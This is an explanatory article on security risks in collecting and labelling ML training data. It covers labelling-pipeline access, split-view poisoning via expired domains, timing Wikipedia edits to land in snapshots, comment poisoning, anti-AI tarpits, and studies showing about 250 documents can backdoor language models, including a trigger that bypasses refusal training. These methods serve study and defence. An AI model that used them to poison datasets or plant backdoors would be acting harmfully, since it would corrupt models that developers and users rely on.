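# Security and Privacy Risks in Collecting and Labelling Data for Machine Learning

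## How does data reach a model, and who can touch it on the way?

Collecting data for machine learning means gathering examples and labelling each with the answer a model should learn. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from such examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Given enough photographs of gears, each labelled "sound" or "defective", training software can produce a model that sorts new photographs the same way. Collection matters for security because anyone who can change the photographs or labels may be able to change what the model does, and anyone who can read them may learn something that the factory, or a person in the picture, wanted to keep private.

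The work has two main stages. Data acquisition means finding, scraping, buying, recording or generating the raw items. Labelling, or annotation, means attaching to each item the answer the model should learn, such as a class, an outline around a scratch, a rating, or a preference between two replies from a chatbot. Some developers employ their own annotators, the people who label the data, and others pay a labelling supplier, a company that recruits annotators and sells labelled data or human feedback.

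Roh, Heo and Whang (2018), in *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning*, drew a map of the techniques. They called collection a bottleneck, because preparing data takes up most of the time in a machine-learning project and new applications often start with few labels or none. Their map has three parts:

- **Acquisition** covers discovery (searching for datasets that already exist), augmentation (adding outside data to one's own) and generation (making new data).
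- **Labelling** covers the reuse of existing labels, crowdsourcing (handing small paid tasks to many people online) and weak supervision (producing large numbers of rough labels with software).
- **Improvement** covers cleaning or relabelling a dataset, making training more tolerant of errors, and starting from a model that someone else has trained.

Their running example is Sally, a data scientist in a factory that makes components such as gears. She wants a model that detects scratches, dents and foreign substances in photographs of parts. Sally is fictional, but Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues (2021) worked on the same task in *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products*, using defect data from Philips Consumer Lifestyle.

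### From camera or web to a folder of images

Sally has no data at first, so she may install cameras over the production line. Few people can access the data at this point: the camera operators, the network and storage administrators, and perhaps the firm that maintains the equipment. Any of them could copy the images, which may show an unreleased product or a worker's face, and those with write access could replace some of the images.

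If she searches for existing data instead, the list of people who can touch it grows. Large companies keep internal stores of datasets, called data lakes. Roh and colleagues describe GOODS, a Google system that catalogues tens of billions of the company's datasets after they are created, without any work from their owners. GOODS also records which datasets went into which others, so a user can trace a dataset back to its sources. The same links show how far a change can spread, since a colleague who edits an early dataset may alter everything other teams later build from it.

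Outside the company, Sally can use data marketplaces, the competition site Kaggle or Google Dataset Search, where publishers write the descriptions of their own datasets. A public image dataset may be a set of files or only a list of links. The dataset's maintainer controls the list. The owner of each website controls the picture behind the link, as does anyone who has bought the domain since it expired. The hosting platform controls the copy that Sally downloads. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes how easily tampered data can reach a collector. A dataset's owner posts a description, a search engine crawls it, and the collector harvests the data without knowing about the tampering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, warns that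 any large dataset may contain adversarial content.

Augmentation has two meanings, and they differ in who gains access. Roh and colleagues use the word for adding outside information to one's own data, such as a parts catalogue that Sally matches to her photographs. Each such source brings in another outsider. In the 2021 survey, Whang and colleagues use it for distorting or combining items the collector already holds, as when software rotates a photograph to make a second one. This gives nobody new access, though a rotated copy of a tampered image may well be tampered too.

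Sally can also pay crowd workers to find or take pictures, or she can generate them with software. One method trains two neural networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. If she downloads a finished generator, its maker influences every image it produces.

### From images to labels

Suppose only a few of Sally's photographs have labels. In self-training, the simplest way to reuse those labels, she trains a model on the labelled photographs, runs it on the rest, adds its most confident predictions to the labelled set, and repeats until every photograph has a label. Whoever supplied the first labels therefore influences all the others.

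If she has a budget, she can use a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or a labelling supplier. Each annotator sees the images in their queue and can change only their own labels. A common safeguard is to give each image to several workers and take the majority answer. The supplier usually holds the images, the instructions, all the answers and the workers' details, so a breach like the one at the supplier Mercor is serious.

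Weak supervision shifts control over labels to whoever writes the labelling rules. A labelling function is a small program that either returns a label for an item or abstains. In Sally's case, software turns defects that crowd workers have marked on some images into such functions, then combines their votes into labels for many more images. The combining model gives less weight to outliers and to functions that closely copy one another. Its accuracy still depends on the functions being reasonably good, and one function may label thousands of photographs, whereas an annotator labels one at a time.

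Improvement gives others one last way to influence a model. If Sally starts from a pretrained model she found on a public hub, the people who trained it have shaped her result without touching any of her data.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, sort the people with access into four classes. Their subject is language models, but the classes fit a factory too:

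- External adversaries have no legitimate access and work through public data or a compromised source. The website owner who swaps a picture belongs here.
- Insiders, such as a compromised annotator, corrupt the data where people create it.
- Supply-chain intermediaries run the platforms and maintain the software that the material passes through.
- End users have legitimate access to the finished system. They matter to collection because developers often feed their corrections back into training, as when a line worker presses a button to report a wrong verdict on a gear.

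Batzolis and colleagues treat labelling as a separate stage from data sourcing because different people have access and different things are exposed: the labels, the annotators' personal data and the labelling platform.

Roh and colleagues' survey covers cost, scale and quality, and mentions hostile data only in passing. They note that some crowd workers "may even be spammers", that one cleaning system also removes poisoned data, and that some labels may be adversarial. They mention privacy once, when describing a method for generating synthetic tables, and include neither subject in their closing list of research challenges. That is a fair choice for a survey of data management, but the techniques rely on assumptions that an attacker can exploit. Majority voting corrects mistakes that workers make independently, but it is much less effective when several workers have agreed on the wrong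 answer. Facts that software extracts from the web are treated as correct by default. The emphasis had shifted by 2021, when Whang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier survey, gave poisoning its own subsection and described it as a serious issue. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) studies visual inspection, which is Sally's trade, and names poisoning as a threat to industrial systems.

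### One round of interactive labelling

In interactive labelling, a model and a person take turns. It is a compromise, because labelling every photograph by hand is slow and labelling them all by software is unreliable. Suppose Sally has 20,000 photographs and one experienced inspector who can judge 200 a day. Before the first round, the inspector labels a batch and Sally trains a rough model on it.

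**The model ranks the items.** The current model estimates the probability of each label for each unlabelled photograph. A scoring rule called an acquisition function uses these estimates to rank the photographs, and the top ones go to the inspector. Training a model this way is called active learning. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, gives the highest ranks to the photographs with the least certain estimates. With two classes, these are the ones with probabilities nearest 0.5, so a gear with a 0.52 chance of being defective ranks above one with a 0.97 chance.

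Once there are three classes, the rules can pick different items. Suppose the model gives photograph A probabilities of 0.50 for "scratch", 0.45 for "dent" and 0.05 for "sound", and gives photograph B 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. A rule based only on the top probability picks B, because 0.40 is lower than 0.50. Margin sampling picks the item with the smallest gap between the two most probable labels, which is A, with a gap of 0.05 against 0.10. (Roh and colleagues mistakenly write "largest" instead of "smallest".) A third rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels, and picks B. Another method, query-by-committee, trains several models and picks the items on which they disagree most.

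In their Philips study, Trajkova and colleagues found that active learning reduced the labelling effort without making the models worse. It saves effort by leaving most photographs unseen, which is the first point where Sally has to rely on trust. She trusts the model's estimates of where it is weak, and she trusts whoever supplied the photographs, since the contents of the photographs determine the ranking. According to *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022), defective parts that the model misclassifies as sound can go unlabelled because the ranking never sends them to a person.

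**The model proposes labels.** The labelling tool may show each photograph with a pre-label, a label that a model suggests before a person looks at the item. *OneLabeler* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a system for building labelling tools, notes that pre-labels change the annotator's job from creating labels to verifying and correcting them. The suggestion may come from Sally's own model, a pretrained model or a fixed rule. The inspector has to decide how far to believe the suggestion, usually without knowing who built the model or rule that produced it.

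**A person confirms or corrects.** Many researchers trust this step. Roh and colleagues note that active learning assumes very accurate workers. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, go further and argue that a user who validates inputs and intermediate results helps to prevent attacks. This is plausible if the tampering is visible and the user is honest and attentive, but it gives no protection if the user is the attacker. Wondimu and colleagues also describe a learning method that only requires each answer to be correct with a probability above one half, and allows the wrong answers to be as damaging as possible. Even with this method, errors are assumed to occur by chance, whereas a bribed inspector can answer correctly for every ordinary gear and wrongly for the one type that matters.

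**The tool stores the label, and someone may check it.** In OneLabeler, all the components of a labelling tool read and write to one shared data store, and several annotators can work from the same database. This is convenient, but a software maker or an intruder with access to the store could alter labels that the inspector got right. Checking is easy to neglect. Zhang and colleagues analysed 36 flowcharts of labelling workflows from 33 papers and extracted 188 phrases that described a step. Of these, 49 concerned the labelling itself, 34 the selection of items, and only 6 quality assurance. The count is better evidence of designers' attention than of what happens in practice, because a flowchart shows only the steps its designers thought worth drawing.

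**The model retrains.** Sally adds the 200 new labels to the training set, trains the model again and starts another round. A wrong label now affects the next ranking and the next set of pre-labels as well as the final model.

At large scale, models also take over part of the checking. *SAM 3* (2025) describes this process for a model that finds and outlines every instance of a named object in an image or video. One model proposes phrases for an image and another draws candidate outlines. Annotators accept or reject the outlines, then check whether any instance is missing, and people correct the images that fail this second check. In the first phase, people did all the checking and produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The developers then used those accept-or-reject decisions to train models to do the annotators' work. These models roughly doubled throughput, and the second phase added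 122 million pairs while the developers retrained SAM 3 six times. Human judgements from the first phase therefore influenced labels for images that no person had checked, and errors in those judgements, accidental or deliberate, could have spread to those labels too.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorised changes to the data or the system. An annotator violates it by deliberately marking cracked gears as sound. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the data can see it. A supplier's employee violates it by copying photographs of an unreleased gearbox. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. Someone attacks it by planting so many bad labels that Sally's model rejects half of all good gears and the line has to stop.

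Specialists in attacks on machine learning use these words slightly differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies an attack by its effect on the model. It therefore counts tampering that ruins the model for everyone as an availability attack, even if the attacker did it by corrupting data, and uses "integrity violation" for attacks that make the model produce the errors the attacker wants. Like others in the field, NIST uses "privacy" where traditional security specialists use "confidentiality", and it concentrates on what leaks out of a model in use. "Confidentiality" fits Sally's photographs better, because they can leak from a supplier's server before any model exists.

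The terms for attacks on training data, as NIST and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the subject, broadly use them, are these:

| Term | Meaning | In Sally's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves | A rival plants doctored gear photographs in a public dataset that Sally downloads |
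| Backdoor | A planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern is present | The model spots scratches as usual but passes any gear with a blue dot on it |
| Trigger | The pattern that activates a backdoor | The blue dot |
| Clean-label attack | Poisoning that alters the items but leaves labels that look correct to a person | The rival makes faint changes to photographs of sound gears, and the inspector rightly labels them "sound" |
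| Label-only attack | Poisoning that changes the labels and leaves the items untouched | An annotator labels photographs of cracked gears "sound" |
| Poison rate | Poisoned items as a share of the training data | 200 poisoned photographs in a set of 20,000, or 1% |
| Poison count | The absolute number of poisoned items | 200, whatever the size of the set |

A trigger can take forms other than a dot. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds: patches that replace a small area of the image, patterns blended into the image, and natural-looking changes such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. For Sally, the last kind might be a certain tray under the gear. Whatever the trigger, a backdoor attack requires both access to the training data and someone to put the trigger in front of the finished model. In the dot example, that person must put the dot on a defective gear before it reaches the camera.

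The attacks a person can carry out depend largely on their place in the pipeline. A website owner can alter a picture but cannot control the label if Sally's inspector assigns it later, so the clean-label attack is the natural choice. NIST gives a similar example from computer security, where attackers can submit files to a malware-analysis service but antivirus tools decide the labels. An annotator can usually change only the labels, which Cinà and colleagues call label-flip poisoning. A supplier or an intruder in the shared store may be able to change both pictures and labels.

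If a dataset grows while the number of poisoned items stays the same, the poison rate falls but the poison count does not. If D is the clean data and P the poisoned items, the rate is |P| / (|D| + |P|) and the count is |P|. When Sally's collection grows from 20,000 photographs to 200,000 and the rival adds nothing, the count stays at 200 and the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker who needs a fixed rate must therefore plant ten times as many images in the larger set, but one who needs only a fixed count can plant the same number as before.

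## Can an outsider plant data where collectors will pick it up?

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has already got poisoned data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether a stranger with little money and no inside help could do this. They found an attack for each of the usual ways of publishing a very large dataset. Some publishers release only a list of links, while others copy the content at a set time and release the copy, called a snapshot.

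### Buying the domain behind a link

LAION-5B is a list of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy concerns, which discourages publishers from distributing copies. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset therefore runs a downloader, a program that visits each address and saves what it finds.

Carlini and colleagues call their attack on such lists split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address. Suppose a gear maker's website shows a photograph of a gear when the maintainer records the address and caption. The firm later closes and stops paying for its domain name. A stranger buys the name and puts a different picture at the old address. Everyone who then downloads the dataset receives the stranger's picture with the original caption.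 The stranger does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, but must keep paying for the domain.

To measure how much of each dataset was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They excluded names that squatters were reselling, since buying those is slow and expensive. They later added three datasets from 2023. The image counts below are the buyable share multiplied by the dataset's size.

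| Dataset and year | Items (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Images that buys (about) | Downloads a month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF (2023) | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 37,500 | not given |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,200 | not given |
| OBELISC (2023) | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,300 | not given |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
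| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 | 2 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 | not given |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
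| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

The oldest datasets have the largest share of expired domains, but spending $1,000 on expired domains would give an attacker control of far more images in the large recent datasets. A dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the images had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

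The study's best-known figure is that $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is 40,800 images in LAION-400M, at about 0.15 cents each, or 74,700 in COYO-700M, at about 0.08 cents each. The price per image rises with the size of the purchase, because a sensible attacker first buys the domains that hold the most images per dollar. Spending $1,000 on LAION-400M buys at least 204,000 images, at most half a cent each.

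These prices are for any images, but an attacker usually needs particular ones. Because the captions are fixed, an attacker who wants a model to mistake a certain photograph for an apple needs addresses whose captions already mention apples. These addresses are scattered over many domains, and each domain also includes pictures with irrelevant captions.

### What the swapped pictures did to a model

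Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, so that nobody else received a poisoned image. They chose ten object names, each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains that were for sale, and kept the total price of the domains for all ten under $1,000. An attacker who needs particular captions could therefore pay as much as $100 for 1,000 images, compared with about $1.50 at the $60 purchase's rate of 0.15 cents per image. For a rarer target, such as one make of gearbox, the domains for sale might not have 1,000 suitable captions.

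For each name, the researchers replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated photograph. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions, on the altered dataset. In six cases out of ten, the trained model gave the photograph the wrong name they had chosen. Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the data. (An appendix misprints this as 0.000025%.) In a parallel test, they put ten harmless photographs under captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, 1,000 times each. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that relies on a CLIP model, and this filter then flagged nine of the ten photographs as unsuitable.

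The 60% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from ten photographs and a single training run. That run included the images for both tests, up to 20,000 in total (about 0.005% of the data), though the result for each photograph depended mainly on its own 1,000 copies. A collector who removes duplicates could easily catch 1,000 copies of one picture, and the researchers do not describe removing duplicates. An attacker might avoid detection by varying the copies, but the researchers did not test this.

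### Who would have received the pictures?

A swapped picture reaches only the people who download the dataset after the swap. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests, answering each with "not found" instead of a picture. The server received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in that dataset, including some on each of the six domains, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests.

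More than 800 downloads passed this test, and an attacker could have poisoned every one. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the average was between 67 and 133 downloads a month. The true number of users is probably higher. A team that spread its download over several machines could fail the test, and many people use smaller datasets drawn from the LAION lists instead of downloading a whole list.

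Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, searching for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. Nobody had saved the original images for LAION-400M, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of the pictures and found that about 183 million had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

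This is decent evidence that nobody had made large, crude swaps in two datasets by August 2022, but much weaker evidence that nobody had made small or subtle ones. An attacker who altered pictures slightly could have kept the summaries almost the same, and 1,000 changed images are easy to miss among 183 million.

### Timing an edit for a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes. An attacker who vandalises an article at a random moment will therefore rarely affect a training set. But Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. If an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot process copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer undoes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

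The difficulty is knowing when the process will reach a given article. In 2022, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own range of articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the start time, and the speed hardly varied from one snapshot to the next. An attacker could therefore use the previous snapshot as a timetable:

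predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

If the last Wikipedia snapshot started at midnight and copied an article at 6:10, the attacker expects a new one that starts at 2:00 to copy it at 8:10. Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but the edit history narrows down the time. The snapshot must have copied the article after the last edit it includes and before the first edit it misses. Those edits may be days apart for one article, but edits to neighbouring articles in the same range narrow the estimate further. Allowing for errors in both steps, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could place an edit, on average, within an hour of when the article is copied. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than an hour.

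An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that someone undoes it first. For each article, the researchers estimated the chance of avoiding both, using the least favourable time consistent with the evidence. They then averaged over all articles and chose the best safety margin. They describe the result, 6.5%, as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. As a success rate, it means that someone who edits 100 articles once each should expect six or seven of the edits to appear in the snapshot.

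An attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5% of all Wikipedia, because the site limits the rate of edits and bans abusive accounts. But for a few chosen articles, 6.5% may be too low an estimate, because an attacker can restore an edit after someone removes it. The researchers studied only past edits and made none of their own, which was the ethical choice but means they did not test the attack.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets, because a shorter snapshot is easier to predict. Of the 35 other languages in the study, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

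Wikipedia's share of the training data for English models varies widely. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Poisoning 6.5% of the Wikipedia articles would affect about 0.004% of Dolma 3.

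### Do hashes and delayed snapshots work?

An old remedy for split-view poisoning is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture when adding it to the list, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash no longer matches. This stops the attack if the original picture was harmless.

A strict hash check also rejects many harmless images, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image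 to match it, so Carlini and colleagues do not regard it as a real defence. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes.

This drawback probably explains why the warning had a mixed effect. The maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three LAION lists from 2022 added hashes of the image contents after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But LAION-400M's maintainers made checking the hashes optional, according to the researchers, "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all lacked hashes, though they came out after the first version of the paper.

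The reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack exposes no new weakness, because it works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections. Both statements can be true, but the reply matters more to someone about to download a dataset.

Publishing hashes protects a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. FaceScrub and PubFig have long had hashes, but when the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one of the six could check them. For larger lists the main tool is img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added a hash check to img2dataset, but users have to turn it on.

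There is little sign that the tool has become stricter since. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded in April 2025 that the tool's code had last changed in August 2024. In August 2026, PyPI's *img2dataset* page described a default setting that skips images whose websites send a "no AI" signal. This lets honest publishers opt out, but it does not stop an attacker, who can leave the signal out. In 2026, then, users can protect a download of the six lists that have hashes if they turn on the check and accept the loss of images.

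Hashes also can't detect a file that shows different text to people and software, because every user receives the same file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) applies the split-view idea to PDFs in which the text on the page differs from the text that software extracts. Many PDF readers and language-model services were vulnerable. Some fairly lightweight defences helped but did not stop every attack.

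To defend against frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggest making the timing of snapshots harder to exploit. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a malicious edit (five minutes is typical, but a few slow cases raise the average), so an edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot for roughly 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would raise the share of bad edits removed from about 50% to 90%. Both defences fail if no volunteer recognises an edit as malicious, and they are weaker for articles that few people watch. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared, but the paper does not report any change to the schedule.

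### Comments on other people's websites

A developer who collects text from the whole web can't use hashes to check it for tampering, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it. An outsider can add text to some of those pages by posting comments, without buying anything.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. They then placed poisoned comments in stored copies of those pages and ran them through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. The comment survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed every filter:

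0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset. Earlier experiments needed that many documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. If the attacker looks for pages with comment sections first, the chance is about 4% per page, and about 6,300 pages would be enough, assuming that every site accepts the comment and a crawler collects the page afterwards. Real sites have spam filters and logins, and the researchers posted nothing on live websites, so the true number is probably higher.

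Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This comparison slightly overstates what an attacker is likely to achieve, because reaching 0.13% would require commenting on every suitable page in the crawl. The researchers also tested advertisements, which failed because the crawler saves a page before the advertisement loads.

### Campaigns to poison AI crawlers

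Some people try to plant bad data openly, as a protest. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that had started the week before, in January 2026. It generates an endless supply of faulty text and code, which website owners can serve to AI crawlers. Its members write on the project's website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

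Other projects try mainly to waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit that leads crawlers into an endless maze of pages filled with computer-generated nonsense. Its creator hopes to raise the cost of training and perhaps damage models, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. OpenAI replied that it designs its systems to be resilient to such efforts.

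In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that three of them examined 322 samples from Poison Fountain and found at least one false fact, misused programming function or logical error in 68% of them. The team then searched the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, 495 different Nepenthes pages and 55 pages from a blogger's homemade tarpit. All of these came from sites that the tools' own developers run. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked did not appear in Common Crawl.

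Common Crawl is only an archive, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a finished training set built from it. They found one Nepenthes page in the two crawls they scanned, which contain more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's source material ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

The filters that developers use offer uneven protection. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through public versions of four:

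| Filtering process | Poison Fountain output that passed | Ordinary material that passed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% of raw GitHub code |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% of raw web pages |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% of raw web pages |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% of raw web pages |

The text comparison needs some care, because most of the raw web pages were not in English and the filters remove such pages. Even so, the filters check a document's form, not its correctness. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and real technical manuals fail that rule even more often. In a reconstruction of the homemade tarpit, 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's filters when paragraphs ended with a full stop, and 16.4% passed when they did not. Despite the high figure for code, someone would first have to upload the faulty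 code to a public repository, because that is where StarCoder2's developers collect code. A tool for doing so already exists.

No one has yet shown that any of this has changed a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train one on the material, and 14 archived documents are very few. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that an October 2025 paper by Anthropic inspired Poison Fountain, and summarises the paper as showing that a few documents can "degrade model quality". But the paper's 250-document result concerns a backdoor, which an attacker plants by repeating one lesson. Poison Fountain spreads thousands of unrelated mistakes, and there is no reason to expect so few documents to do comparable damage that way.

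Graf and colleagues came closest to testing this, using planted comments that favoured one brand over another. When such comments made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank to 2.6 points.

Some reports of poisoned chatbots involve web search rather than training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. That is too fast for a developer to have collected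 the page and trained a new model on it, so the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web. The story would probably disappear from their answers once the page was removed.

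## How much planted data does it take to change a model?

Researchers long assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data. When Yiming Zhang's team planted backdoors in language models in 2024, for example, their attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. If the assumption is right, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker must plant more of it.

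Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, and it failed for the backdoors they studied. The attacks' success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and 250 were enough for every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

### The 250-document result

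Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

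The poisoned documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally the rest of the time. Each contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 opening passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between those two numbers.

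The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The next table compares this with the older assumption. The third column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need for a 0.1% share.

| Parameters | Training tokens (about) | Documents for a 0.1% share (about) | Share that 250 documents make up |
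|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the planted examples by clean text. Another plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the planted examples.

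They repeated the test with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Training software adjusts the model once per batch of data, and the attack needed somewhat more examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. Documents scattered through a web crawl would rarely share a batch, so a real attacker would seldom have this problem.

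When the researchers continued training on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had planted it, but they had too few cases to explain why.

### Fine-tuning needs even fewer examples

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, which is the longest stage of training. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

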